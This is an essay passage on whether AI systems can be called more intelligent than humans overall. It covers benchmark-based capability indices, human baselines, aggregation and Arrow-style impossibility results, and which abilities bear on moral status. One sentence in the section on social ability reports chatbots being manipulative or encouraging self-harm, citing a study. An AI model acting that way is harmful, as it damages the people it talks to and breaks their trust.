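In late August 2026 the lab replaced the single axis with four. It used nine tiers of human test-takers: average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, committees of each of these three groups, top performers, and two levels of high-school student. The researchers still dropped eight tests that are easy for people from the one-axis version, but they kept all of them in the four-axis version. Each test-taker is scored on four abilities, and the weight of each ability varies by test, so a person can beat a model on one test and lose to it on another. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The four-axis version was much better than a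 single axis at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

They named each axis after looking at the tests that depend on it most.

| Axis | Tests that depend on it most | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | above all nine human tiers |
| Agentic Capabilities | long tasks, including software work | about level with skilled generalists |
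| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and another puzzle test, VPCT | probably above average people, below experts |
| Legacy QA | older question-answering tests | below people, but based on old models |

Models lead people by a wide margin on science questions. On the hazardous-chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and people with PhDs in the field scored 43%. The researchers think this gap reflects how broadly models can recall facts more than an ability to do science. People's lead on Legacy QA means little, because the tests that best define that axis were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier.

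Missing data seriously limits the study. Only 6% of the table of scores is filled in, because most models have taken few of the tests and most groups of people have taken even fewer. Many different sets of abilities would explain so few scores equally well. When the researchers ran their program repeatedly without further assumptions, it settled on two different sets of axes.

They therefore added two assumptions. The first is that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before, though the data can override this. The second is a partial ordering of the human tiers, which the data cannot override. For example, experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee at least as good as any of its members.

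The finding that experts beat AI models at abstract puzzles rests mostly on the ordering, which assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists. That assumption sounds reasonable, but it rules out a chemist who is worse at puzzles than a generalist. None of the expert scores in the data come from the three puzzle tests that mainly define Fluid Intelligence. The human scores on those tests come from average people, panels of average people and, for ARC-AGI, science and technology graduates who count as skilled generalists.

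Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs reached a different solution that fits the scores equally well. In that solution, the best models are still below the average person on puzzles, and the human tiers are so much lower on agentic tasks that AI would soon be ahead of all of them. Only the models' lead on science questions is nearly the same in both solutions.

The study is also slightly out of date because it came out just before GPT-6 Astra. A newer version would probably put the best models higher on puzzles, where the researchers had projected that AI would pass the top human tiers in 2027 and 2028. But if the best model is ahead of a person on one of the four axes and behind on another, deciding which is ahead overall would require a rule for weighting the axes, and test scores can't provide that rule.

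### A score based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of studies of how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrower abilities below those.

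Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total, so an AI that matches a well-educated adult on all ten gets 100%. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points out of 10 for visual processing and none for storing new long-term memories. Newer models would probably do better.

Unlike the Epoch index, this measure includes many things people find easy. But it can't show that an AI is superior to people, because no ability can earn more than 10 points. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that can help prove the Riemann Hypothesis would get no extra credit for it. A model that scored 100% would at least match the well-educated adult, but the score would not show whether it was better or by how much.

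The total also doesn't show where a model falls short. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total, and say that other weightings would also be reasonable.

It is also unclear who the well-educated adult is. Hendrycks and colleagues say 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover, not someone who merely has a degree. Their example questions include ones about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. I expect most graduates would miss at least one, and some would miss both.

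A typical educated adult would also score below 100%, so a model's score of 57% doesn't mean it has 57% of that person's ability.

### Which people are the baseline?

Any comparison of AI with people depends on which people are chosen, and the published baselines differ widely. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the test's creators chose the Diamond questions partly because non-experts had got them wrong. Experts who checked the questions for the creators scored 81%, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 70%, so a model that scored 75% would rank below the first group of experts and above the second.

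Some human baselines come from very few people. For the hardest problems in MATH, a popular mathematics test, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's skilled-generalist score is 40%. It comes from one computer science PhD student who, according to the test's creators, does not especially like mathematics. The score for the tier above, 90%, comes from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lab cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that most human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons with AI.

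A model's rank also depends on whether it is compared with a committee or an average team. The lab's expert-committee score on FrontierMath is 35%, which counts every problem that at least one team solved in Epoch's 2025 contest. The average team solved about 19%. Both scores fairly describe what people did in that contest, but a model that solved 25% of the problems would rank above the average team and below the committee.

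METR estimates how long a task would take a new hire or contractor who knows the field and its tools but has never seen the particular project. That is a sensible choice for predicting how useful an AI will be at work. METR bases its times only on successful attempts, so people who failed at a task don't affect its estimate.

*Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* describes a project that aims to represent the world's population on many separate ability scales. This would avoid relying on whichever students or online workers were available, but would also lower the human standard on any skill that depends on schooling. An AI might therefore pass "humans" on a chemistry scale long before it passed chemists.

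Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" has no precise meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to use, how to combine them or how much time and equipment to allow. He is right that the phrase is incomplete, but researchers can complete it by naming the people, the tasks and the conditions. "Better than 16 office workers at these tasks in an hour" is a clear claim, though a much narrower one than "superior to humans".

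The theory behind the reversed argument partly determines which baseline to use. On a capacity-based account, the relevant comparison is between an AI and each individual person. A committee of experts may be a useful standard for judging an AI's mathematics, but no single member has the abilities of the whole committee. An average is also unsuitable, since an AI that beats the average person can still be worse than millions of people. Even if researchers agreed on a single scale, an AI within the human range would rank above some people and below others, and the argument would apply only to the people below it.

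## Is "more intelligent overall" a coherent comparison?

So far the obstacles to putting AI systems and people on one scale have been practical, such as missing data and small human baselines. Some philosophers think better data would not help, because "more intelligent overall" doesn't name one definite comparison.

### The case against a linear scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticise what they call the linear model of intelligence, which assumes that every intelligent being can be placed at least roughly on one line, with chess programs below people, artificial general intelligence about level with people, and superintelligence above them.

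The paper builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's work on "savant" systems, which greatly exceed people in some applications and fall far below them in others. Schneider counts chatbots such as ChatGPT among them. She observes that even if companies fixed a chatbot's many weaknesses, they would have to make it worse at other tasks for it to perform like a normal human. So people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be wrong.

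Savant systems are compatible with a single scale of intelligence, though. An AI could match a person's overall intelligence with a different mixture of strengths and weaknesses, just as hikers can reach the three-quarters mark of a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that overall intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

One of their complaints is that the human standard keeps shifting. For example, people regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. This seems to be the weakest part of their case, since people may have learned that chess takes less general ability than they had thought.

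Critics also complain that the standard is vague. Suppose researchers list every kind of intellectual task, give each a weight, score a system on all of them and combine the results. The system might get 3.56 on one such model, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

Finally, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is arguably unprincipled to make humans the standard for general intelligence. People learn languages easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions. They can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that putting a self-driving car in a chess tournament and concluding that it lacks general intelligence is as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for these limitations.

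If a single underlying ability made beings good at everything, we could rank them by how much of it they had, without choosing how to weight different skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an ability exists even in people. Seeing the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. The general factors in test scores don't show that people and AI models share such an ability either, since none of them covers both.

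Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose treating intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. They call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think like us. A dog's intelligence is more like ours than an octopus's is, but that doesn't make the dog more intelligent.

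A strange intelligence should make mistakes that people wouldn't. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, but an image classifier will mislabel it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of these images that people can't see, though critics have taken the errors as proof that the classifier never understood what it was looking at. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle might be enough to place a system far below people if intelligence were a single quantity, but if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake is evidence of a blind spot, much as optical illusions are in people.

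### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from almost the same definition and does produce a single number. In its setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. An agent that always guesses one will be right half the time, and an agent that always guesses two will be right a quarter of the time. The agent can be a program or a person pressing buttons, so in principle the measure covers both.

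Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- μ is one of these environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the choice of a computer to run the program, known as the reference machine.
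- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so the formula can't give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but the next is 58. Legg and Hutter think intelligent agents prefer the simpler pattern, and they choose the weights so that, on average, the test rewards agents for doing so.

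*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the weights also make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. A program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Legg and Hutter reply that complexity is nearly independent of the machine, because switching machines adds at most the length of a fixed program that translates between them. A few extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a very long text. But in the intelligence formula each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

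Suppose a person can expect a reward of 0.9 in a forest environment and 0.1 in a database environment, and an AI can expect the reverse. On one machine, the forest takes 10 bits to describe and the database takes 20, so the forest gets 1,024 times the database's weight. On these two environments alone, the person then scores about nine times as high as the AI. On a machine that reverses the two lengths, the AI scores about nine times as high as the person, although neither of them has changed.

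Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine gives it close to the highest possible score. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same machine as the test, but can get close to the lowest when the machines differ. One of their constructions gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none.

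Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and perhaps no sensible machine would rank a do-nothing agent above a person. But nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine, and a mathematical attempt by Markus Müller failed in 2010. We could require that the machine need only a short translator from some other machine, but then someone has to choose that other machine. So the formula ranks all possible agents once someone has chosen a machine, but there are many such rankings and no agreed way to choose one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's example of Model X and Model Y raises the same problem.

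### How the rule changes the winner

The same thing happens with ordinary test scores. An aggregation rule turns a being's standing on several dimensions into one overall comparison, and the most familiar such rule is a weighted average. Suppose a person scores 60 on a knowledge test and 95 on a puzzle test, and an AI scores 95 on knowledge and 60 on puzzles. If the knowledge test has weight w and the puzzle test has weight 1 − w, their averages are:

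AI: 95w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 35w

Person: 60w + 95(1 − w) = 95 − 35w

The AI leads exactly when 60 + 35w is greater than 95 − 35w, that is, when the knowledge test's weight, w, is more than one half.

Equal weights give a tie, but they may be less neutral than they sound, because the result depends on the scale used to mark each test. If the puzzle test is marked out of 200 instead of 100, the person has 190 on it and the AI has 120. Adding up the marks then puts the person ahead by 250 to 215.

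The formula for combining scores matters too. Suppose an AI scores 100 and 40 on two tests, and a person scores 65 on both. The AI has the higher average, 70 to 65. If we multiply the scores instead, the person wins by 4,225 to 4,000, because multiplication penalises a serious weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention formulas that would have this effect, and using one might be reasonable, but the scores alone don't determine which formula to use.

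We could try to avoid weights by counting how many tests each contestant wins. Suppose a person, H, and two AI systems, A and B, rank as follows:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A | H | B |
| Puzzles | H | B | A |
| Long tasks | B | A | H |

Suppose two AIs, A and B, and a person, H, are compared on knowledge, puzzles and long tasks. A beats H on knowledge and long tasks, H beats B on knowledge and puzzles, and B beats A on puzzles and long tasks. If winning on most of these abilities counts as being more intelligent overall, then A is more intelligent than H, H is more intelligent than B, and B is more intelligent than A. If greater intelligence gave higher moral status, the ranking by moral status would be circular too.

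Giving each contestant one point for every rival it beats on each test would avoid the circle. If only A and H compete, A wins on knowledge and long tasks and H wins on puzzles, so A leads by 2 to 1. If two more AI models enter, and both place below A and H on knowledge and long tasks but below H and above A on puzzles, A has 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and H has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Whether A counts as more intelligent than the person therefore depends on whether the two other AI models are included.

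### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems like these are unavoidable for a large class of rules that combine individual preferences into one ranking for a society. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply his theorem to words such as "healthy". One person can have a better heart than another but worse bones, so to say who is healthier overall we have to combine the dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden treat each dimension as a voter who ranks the people being compared.

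Suppose we know only the order in which beings rank on each ability. We don't know how far apart they are, or whether a lead on one ability is bigger than a lead on another. If there are at least three beings and a finite number of abilities, no aggregation rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule produces an overall ranking that has no gaps or circles.
- It works whatever the rankings on the separate abilities are.
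- A being that ranks above another on every ability also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two beings depends only on how those two rank on each ability, and not on any third being.
- No single ability always determines the overall order.

Majority voting fails because it can produce circles, and points for placing fail because third parties matter.

If all these conditions governed the word "healthier", it would make no sense to call anyone healthier overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible, since people use such words without trouble, and conclude that at least one condition must be wrong. They consider dropping the condition that the rule must work for all possible rankings, because some combinations are unrealistic. For example, people rarely combine extremely high verbal ability with extremely poor spatial reasoning. But AI does have such uneven abilities, so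 this is a bad condition to drop when comparing it with people. Similar impossibility results hold under several weaker versions of the condition.

Another way out is to rank one being above another overall only when it dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every listed dimension and better on at least one. This rule needs no weights and never ranks beings in a circle, but it leaves gaps. In the example with scores of 60 and 95, neither the AI nor the person ranks higher, and they don't rank equally either. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think there would be far too many such gaps. By this rule, for example, an athlete with poor eyesight is not healthier than a dying patient who sees perfectly.

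Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of abilities gets longer. For Legg and Hutter's list of all environments that a computer could simulate, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other. In the first situation where two agents would act differently, one environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and the second's never, and another environment does the opposite.

We could instead accept circles, which means giving up transitivity. A comparison is transitive if, whenever A is at least as intelligent as B and B is at least as intelligent as C, A is at least as intelligent as C. Without this requirement, we can keep majority voting. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, one of which is that all dimensions count equally. Equal treatment is fair to voters, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden see no reason to extend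 it to dimensions, some of which may matter more. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin reject transitivity for "better than", but theirs is a minority view, and a circle does not tell us whether A or the person ranks higher.

The remaining option is to use more information than how the AI and the person rank on each ability. With temperature, for example, we can also compare the sizes of differences. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is twice as big as a rise from 10 to 15, in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we could measure abilities like this, and it made sense to say that the AI's lead on knowledge is bigger than the person's lead on puzzles, we could use a weighted sum, which would meet all the other conditions.

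D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it plausible that many of these words work in some such way. But infinitely many sets of weights are possible, and the meaning of "healthy" doesn't determine which one to use, so they tentatively conclude that "healthier" is vague.

### Abilities measured on different kinds of scale

A weighted sum of abilities is hard to justify if the abilities are on different kinds of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, argue that at least some multidimensional concepts must have dimensions on different kinds of scale. Intelligence seems likely to be one of them. The number of digits someone can remember is on a ratio scale, since ten digits are twice as many as five. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios aren't, as with temperatures in Celsius. Judges may agree that one essay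 is better than another without being able to say by how much.

Hedden and Nebel discuss two crude fixes. We could treat every scale as only a ranking, which throws away information, or we could invent numbers for the essays, which is arbitrary.

A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya also counts against such mixtures. Suppose the abilities fall into groups that use different kinds of scale, and we can't compare abilities across groups. Khmelnitskaya's conditions resemble Arrow's, but she also requires that tiny changes in scores not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Any rule that meets the rest of her conditions must ignore every group but one. If memory for digits and essay quality were in different groups, at least one of them wouldn't count at all. Hedden and Nebel reply that a factor that never affects how intelligent anything is can hardly be a dimension of intelligence.

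They think the mistake is in a condition about units. A ranking of objects by size shouldn't change because someone measures in half-inches instead of inches, so the theorem requires the ranking to stay the same if we double all the numbers on a scale. But we can't tell from the numbers alone whether someone switched to half-inches or every object became twice as long, so the condition also requires the ranking to stay the same after some real changes.

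Suppose an AI can hold four items in mind and a person can hold only two, but the person writes better essays. The AI's memory advantage might well put it ahead overall. If the AI could hold four million items and the person two million, the advantage would hardly matter, and the essays might put the person ahead. The second case only multiplies both memory scores by a million, so Khmelnitskaya's condition requires the same overall ranking in both cases. It is hard to see why a sensible rule should have to obey that condition.

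Hedden and Nebel replace bare numbers with quantities such as 5 kilograms, which are the same whatever unit we use. A change of units then can't affect the ranking, so there is no longer a good reason to make the ranking ignore real changes. They think this answers both Arrow's theorem and Khmelnitskaya's. If they are right, neither theorem rules out overall comparisons, but we still don't know how to make them. Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular method and suspect that no single method would work for every concept.

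### Four different objections

People who object to "more intelligent overall" may mean that the comparison is meaningless, incomplete, vague, or relative to a purpose, and each of these claims needs its own argument.

It can make sense to call one being more intelligent than another without naming an ability. An AI model that beats its predecessor at everything is more intelligent than its predecessor. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". When all the plausible ways of combining abilities agree, we can make an overall comparison without choosing between them.

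The comparison is incomplete if, for some pairs, neither being is at least as intelligent as the other. Ruth Chang defends a view of this kind in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), arguing that two things can be "on a par" without being equal and without either being better. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative. If they were equally creative, a slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo, but that doesn't seem right either.

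Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine improving the sculptor little by little until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no small improvement could make the sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. An AI and a person with very different strengths might also be on a par.

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl reply in *The Case for Comparability* (2023) that if a word such as "intelligent" applies to two beings at all, one is at least as intelligent as the other. They argue that this explains why some everyday inferences are valid. For example, if nobody in a class is more intelligent than Ann, it seems to follow that Ann is at least as intelligent as everyone in the class. That wouldn't follow if a classmate could be on a par with her, meaning neither more, less nor equally intelligent.

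On this view, cases like Mozart and Michelangelo are vague. One is at least as creative as the other, but it may be indeterminate which. D'Ambrosio and Hedden show how this could happen if a conversation allows several acceptable aggregation rules. A comparison is then definitely true if it is true under all of them, definitely false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise indeterminate.

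This also explains why a small improvement doesn't settle which is more intelligent. If the AI with 95 on knowledge and 60 on puzzles raises its knowledge score to 96, it leads the person when the knowledge test gets more than about 49.3% of the weight, instead of more than 50%. If any weight from 40% to 60% is acceptable, the comparison is still unsettled after the improvement.

A comparison relative to a purpose may not be vague. A law firm that needs someone to summarise old cases could reasonably rank the AI above the person, and a family that needs a carer could reasonably rank the person above the AI, without the two disagreeing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to mean something like this when they write that general intelligence is "always relative to the range of goals and environments of interest". But a purpose usually narrows the range of acceptable weights without reducing it to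 a single one, so the comparison can be both relative and vague.

The arguments in this section mostly support the view that "more intelligent overall" is vague, and that the range of acceptable weights depends on the purpose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a good case that many weightings are about equally plausible, and Leike and Hutter's results show that Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't avoid the problem. But each weighting gives a complete ranking, and many equally plausible complete rankings are what we would expect if the comparison were vague. To show that the comparison is incomplete, we would need a further argument such as Chang's, and vagueness seems to explain her example at least as well, though philosophers still disagree about this.

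Which view is right affects whether an AI counts as more intelligent than a person. Suppose the AI's puzzle score rises from 60 to 90 and its knowledge score stays at 95, while the person still scores 95 on puzzles and 60 on knowledge. The AI now leads if knowledge gets more than one eighth of the weight. If only dominance counts, the two remain unranked because the person is still slightly better at puzzles. If the comparison is vague and every acceptable rule gives knowledge more than one eighth of the weight, the AI is definitely more intelligent. An AI could therefore be cognitively superior to humans without being better at everything, though for an AI with large strengths and large weaknesses the question may have no definite answer.

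In the reversed argument, the comparison is meant to rank moral status, so weights that suit employers or benchmark designers may be the wrong ones.

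## Which abilities bear on moral status, and do tests of AI measure them?

The right weights depend on which abilities give a being moral status, and none of the main proposals includes the ability to answer hard questions correctly.

### The abilities that philosophers name

Immanuel Kant thought that a being has dignity because it is capable of morality, meaning that it can set its own goals and hold itself to principles it recognises as binding. This capacity differs from being good at reasoning. An accountant might be brilliant with numbers but unable to see why a promise gives him any reason to act. Kantians would say he lacks something that an ordinary person who keeps her promises has.

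Singer thinks any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. Killing raises a further issue because someone who is aware of herself as existing over time usually has preferences about her future, such as finishing a degree or seeing her children grow up, and killing her prevents her from fulfilling them. An animal that lives from moment to moment has no such preferences.

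McMahan also considers a being's future, but asks how strong its psychological ties to that future are. A woman who dies at thirty loses a future that she had planned and in which she would have remembered her present life. A newborn who dies loses more years, but had no plans for them and would not have remembered being a newborn. McMahan concludes that the newborn's ties to its future are weaker and that death is a smaller loss to the newborn than to the woman.

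How much a being loses by dying is separate from its moral status, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out. Singer and McMahan both think that death is much worse for an ordinary adult than for most animals. That gives a rescuer a stronger reason to save the adult than a rabbit, even if the two have the same status (McMahan thinks they don't). Similarly, an AI with a long and carefully planned future might have more to lose than a person without having a higher moral status.

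Kagan bases moral status on a range of capacities. Some concern agency, such as making complex plans and reflecting on one's own desires. Others concern welfare, meaning how well a life can go for the being that lives it. According to Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, many plausible theories imply that cognitive, emotional and social differences between animals affect how much welfare they can have.

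Mary Anne Warren argued that moral status depends on several properties, not just one. She gave separate weight to being alive, being able to feel, being a moral agent and having certain relationships, so one being can matter for several reasons.

Another candidate is the capacity to flourish in friendship, work and play. In discussing what people would owe to an AI they created, Schwitzgebel and Garza write that its designers could make it more or less likely to have meaningful work, fulfilling relationships and creative achievements.

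Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status, so whether a being is made of silicon or flesh matters only if it affects how the being thinks, feels or relates to others. Mathematical reasoning is a psychological property, so this view doesn't exclude scores on tests of it. Whether such reasoning bears on moral status depends on which of the accounts above is right.

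### What tests of AI reward

GPQA mostly tests knowledge, FrontierMath tests problem solving and OSWorld tests whether a model can finish a task. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) checked how typical this is by comparing the 37 tests that companies reported when releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 with an existing three-tier list of mental abilities.

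The first tier contains abilities that AI systems have largely mastered, such as understanding language. The second contains those with partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. The third contains those that AI researchers have rarely explored, including empathy, self-reflection, lifelong learning and theory of mind, which means working out what others think and want. The third tier is closest to the philosophers' proposals, but almost all the companies' tests measured only abilities in the first two. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires flexible thinking, and a test of customer service.

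The survey covers releases from late 2025 and includes only the tests that companies choose to report. Academic researchers have tests of some third-tier abilities. GPT-5.2 did the sorting, though Mineault and colleagues repeated it 50 times to check whether the answers were stable.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) combined many of these academic tests. They took 19,535 questions from 22 tests and had two AI models rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each mental ability every question demands. A program then estimated the abilities of six models from their right and wrong answers. If a model tends to fail when a question demands a lot of planning, the program gives it a low level for planning.

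The program also assumes that a weak ability holds a model back. Suppose a question demands knowledge and planning, and a model is 3 points above the demand for knowledge but 1 point below the demand for planning. If strengths made up for weaknesses, the model's overall margin would be the average, 1, which gives it a 73% chance of answering correctly (ignoring a constant that applies to every question). The program instead uses:

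margin = −ln((e^(−3) + e^(1)) / 2) ≈ −0.32

This gives a 42% chance. Prunty and colleagues chose the rule after inventing 20 artificial test-takers with known abilities and checking how well the program could recover those abilities. They acknowledge that this check doesn't show that real tasks work this way.

| Ability | What it covers | Average level of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | remembering facts | 5.59 |
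| Social cognition | understanding other people's emotions and beliefs | 4.08 |
| Language | communicating in words | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | working memory, flexibility, spotting patterns, monitoring one's own thinking | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | remembering events | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | planning, learned skills, imagining outcomes, finding one's way | 1.99 |
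| Instrumental reasoning | causes and effects, what objects are good for | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | knowing that things still exist when out of sight | 0.29 |

The order fits the common view that chatbots are better at language and factual knowledge than at dealing with the physical world. But the gaps are hard to interpret because the researchers defined the demand levels separately for each ability, so a 4 for language is not equivalent to a 4 for planning. The models correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that need factual memory and 57.3% of those that need planning, but these figures are close mainly because nearly every question needs both.

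Prunty and colleagues didn't test any people, so the profile can't show whether a model is above or below the human level at anything. The six models include several small or old ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for planning, at 4.25, and the next best model scored only 2.37, so newer models may be much better planners than the average suggests. But the questions are mostly text and rarely require long plans.

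The researchers began with 18 abilities, and two that matter for moral status do not have their own level in the table. They dropped prospective memory, which means remembering to do what you had planned, because the two AI raters' judgements of how much a question demanded it were unrelated. They merged metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking, with three other abilities because the same questions tended to demand all four.

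### How close the tests come

Prunty and colleagues' collection includes 210 questions on social norms, but moral judgement was not among the 18 abilities, so it has no level. A perfect score on such questions would show that a model knows what people consider right. Kantians care about whether a being acts on moral reasons, including when it could gain by ignoring them, and the score would not show that.

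Of the abilities these studies test, metacognition is the closest to Singer's awareness of oneself over time. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a program for practising three chess positions in which the player can win in one move. None did so reliably in ten attempts, most often because the positions were impossible. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did not change its approach after repeated feedback, though the program already included chess software that could have checked the positions. Mineault and colleagues also cite several studies in which models overestimated their own abilities. They accept that newer models may handle the chess task. But even a model that could always identify when it was likely to be wrong might have no conception of itself as something with a past and a future.

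The ties to one's own future that McMahan describes depend partly on memory. The six models' level for episodic memory is in the middle of the table, but the questions are presumably about events in a passage of text, not anything that happened to the model. Mineault and colleagues say that current models need retraining on huge datasets to take in new information, which fits GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. Prunty and colleagues note that developers can add an external memory, which might partly make up for this.

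It is also unclear what an AI's own future would be. It could be the rest of a conversation, or everything that copies of the same model go on to do. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five nearly identical beings, one of which dies ten minutes later. That death seems less tragic than the death of a being that never split. We can't use test scores to decide how McMahan's view applies to such a case.

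Planning tests come closer to measuring the abilities on the philosophers' lists, since Kagan counts planning as part of agency. But they measure whether a model can plan for a goal someone has given it, which it could do without wanting the goal achieved. Singer is concerned with whether a being has preferences of its own about what happens.

Social ability is better measured. Three of the tests that Prunty and colleagues used, with almost 4,900 questions in total, are about theory of mind, and another 1,200 questions are about emotions. The models did well on these, yet Mineault and colleagues list social reasoning and emotional intelligence among the missing abilities, citing cases in which chatbots were tone-deaf or manipulative or encouraged self-harm. Both could be right because, as Prunty and colleagues warn, a model can pass a theory-of-mind test by matching it to similar tests in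 its training data, and then fail in a new situation. Understanding people's feelings is also only part of friendship, since con artists are often good at it too.

The capacity to feel is the hardest to test. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, write that we don't know what consciousness is or how to test for it. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* also reports a lack of good methods for assessing the moral status of AI systems. Tests of emotional intelligence don't help much, since a system might recognise sadness in a photograph without ever having felt sad.

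Mineault and colleagues think that models lack some abilities because their training data mostly records what people wrote and did, and contains little of the thinking behind it. They call the missing part "cognitive dark matter". If they are right, abilities such as self-reflection will be hard to train and easy to leave out of tests. But they cited ARC-AGI-2 as an example of inflexible thinking, and GPT-6.2 has since nearly mastered that test without any of the brain recordings they propose to use for training.

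### Why a high score says less about an AI

A person who answers PhD-level chemistry questions can almost certainly also make plans, remember her childhood, feel pain and keep a friend, so nobody needs to test her for these. Prunty and colleagues observe that employers rely on the same assumption when they ask job candidates about their special skills rather than whether they can recognise objects or follow a conversation.

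The assumption is safe because the chemist has a human brain and learned chemistry after years as a child and then as a student. An AI learns chemistry from text and practice problems, and it may have none of the other abilities she developed in those years. Skill in chemistry is therefore weaker evidence of those abilities in an AI than in a person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the puzzles in IQ tests correlate, at best, with a wider set of abilities in one species. A chatbot's high IQ score therefore shows only that it can do the puzzles. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status* illustrates the temptation to infer more. It starts from the premise that full moral status seems to require thinking and conscious experience, then looks for evidence in the breadth of an AI's general abilities.

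The general factor among AI models comes from tests of knowledge, reasoning and task completion, so it doesn't by itself show that the best models are also ahead in self-awareness, as a defender of the inference might suggest. Researchers would need to measure self-awareness in the same models and find that it rises with the other scores.

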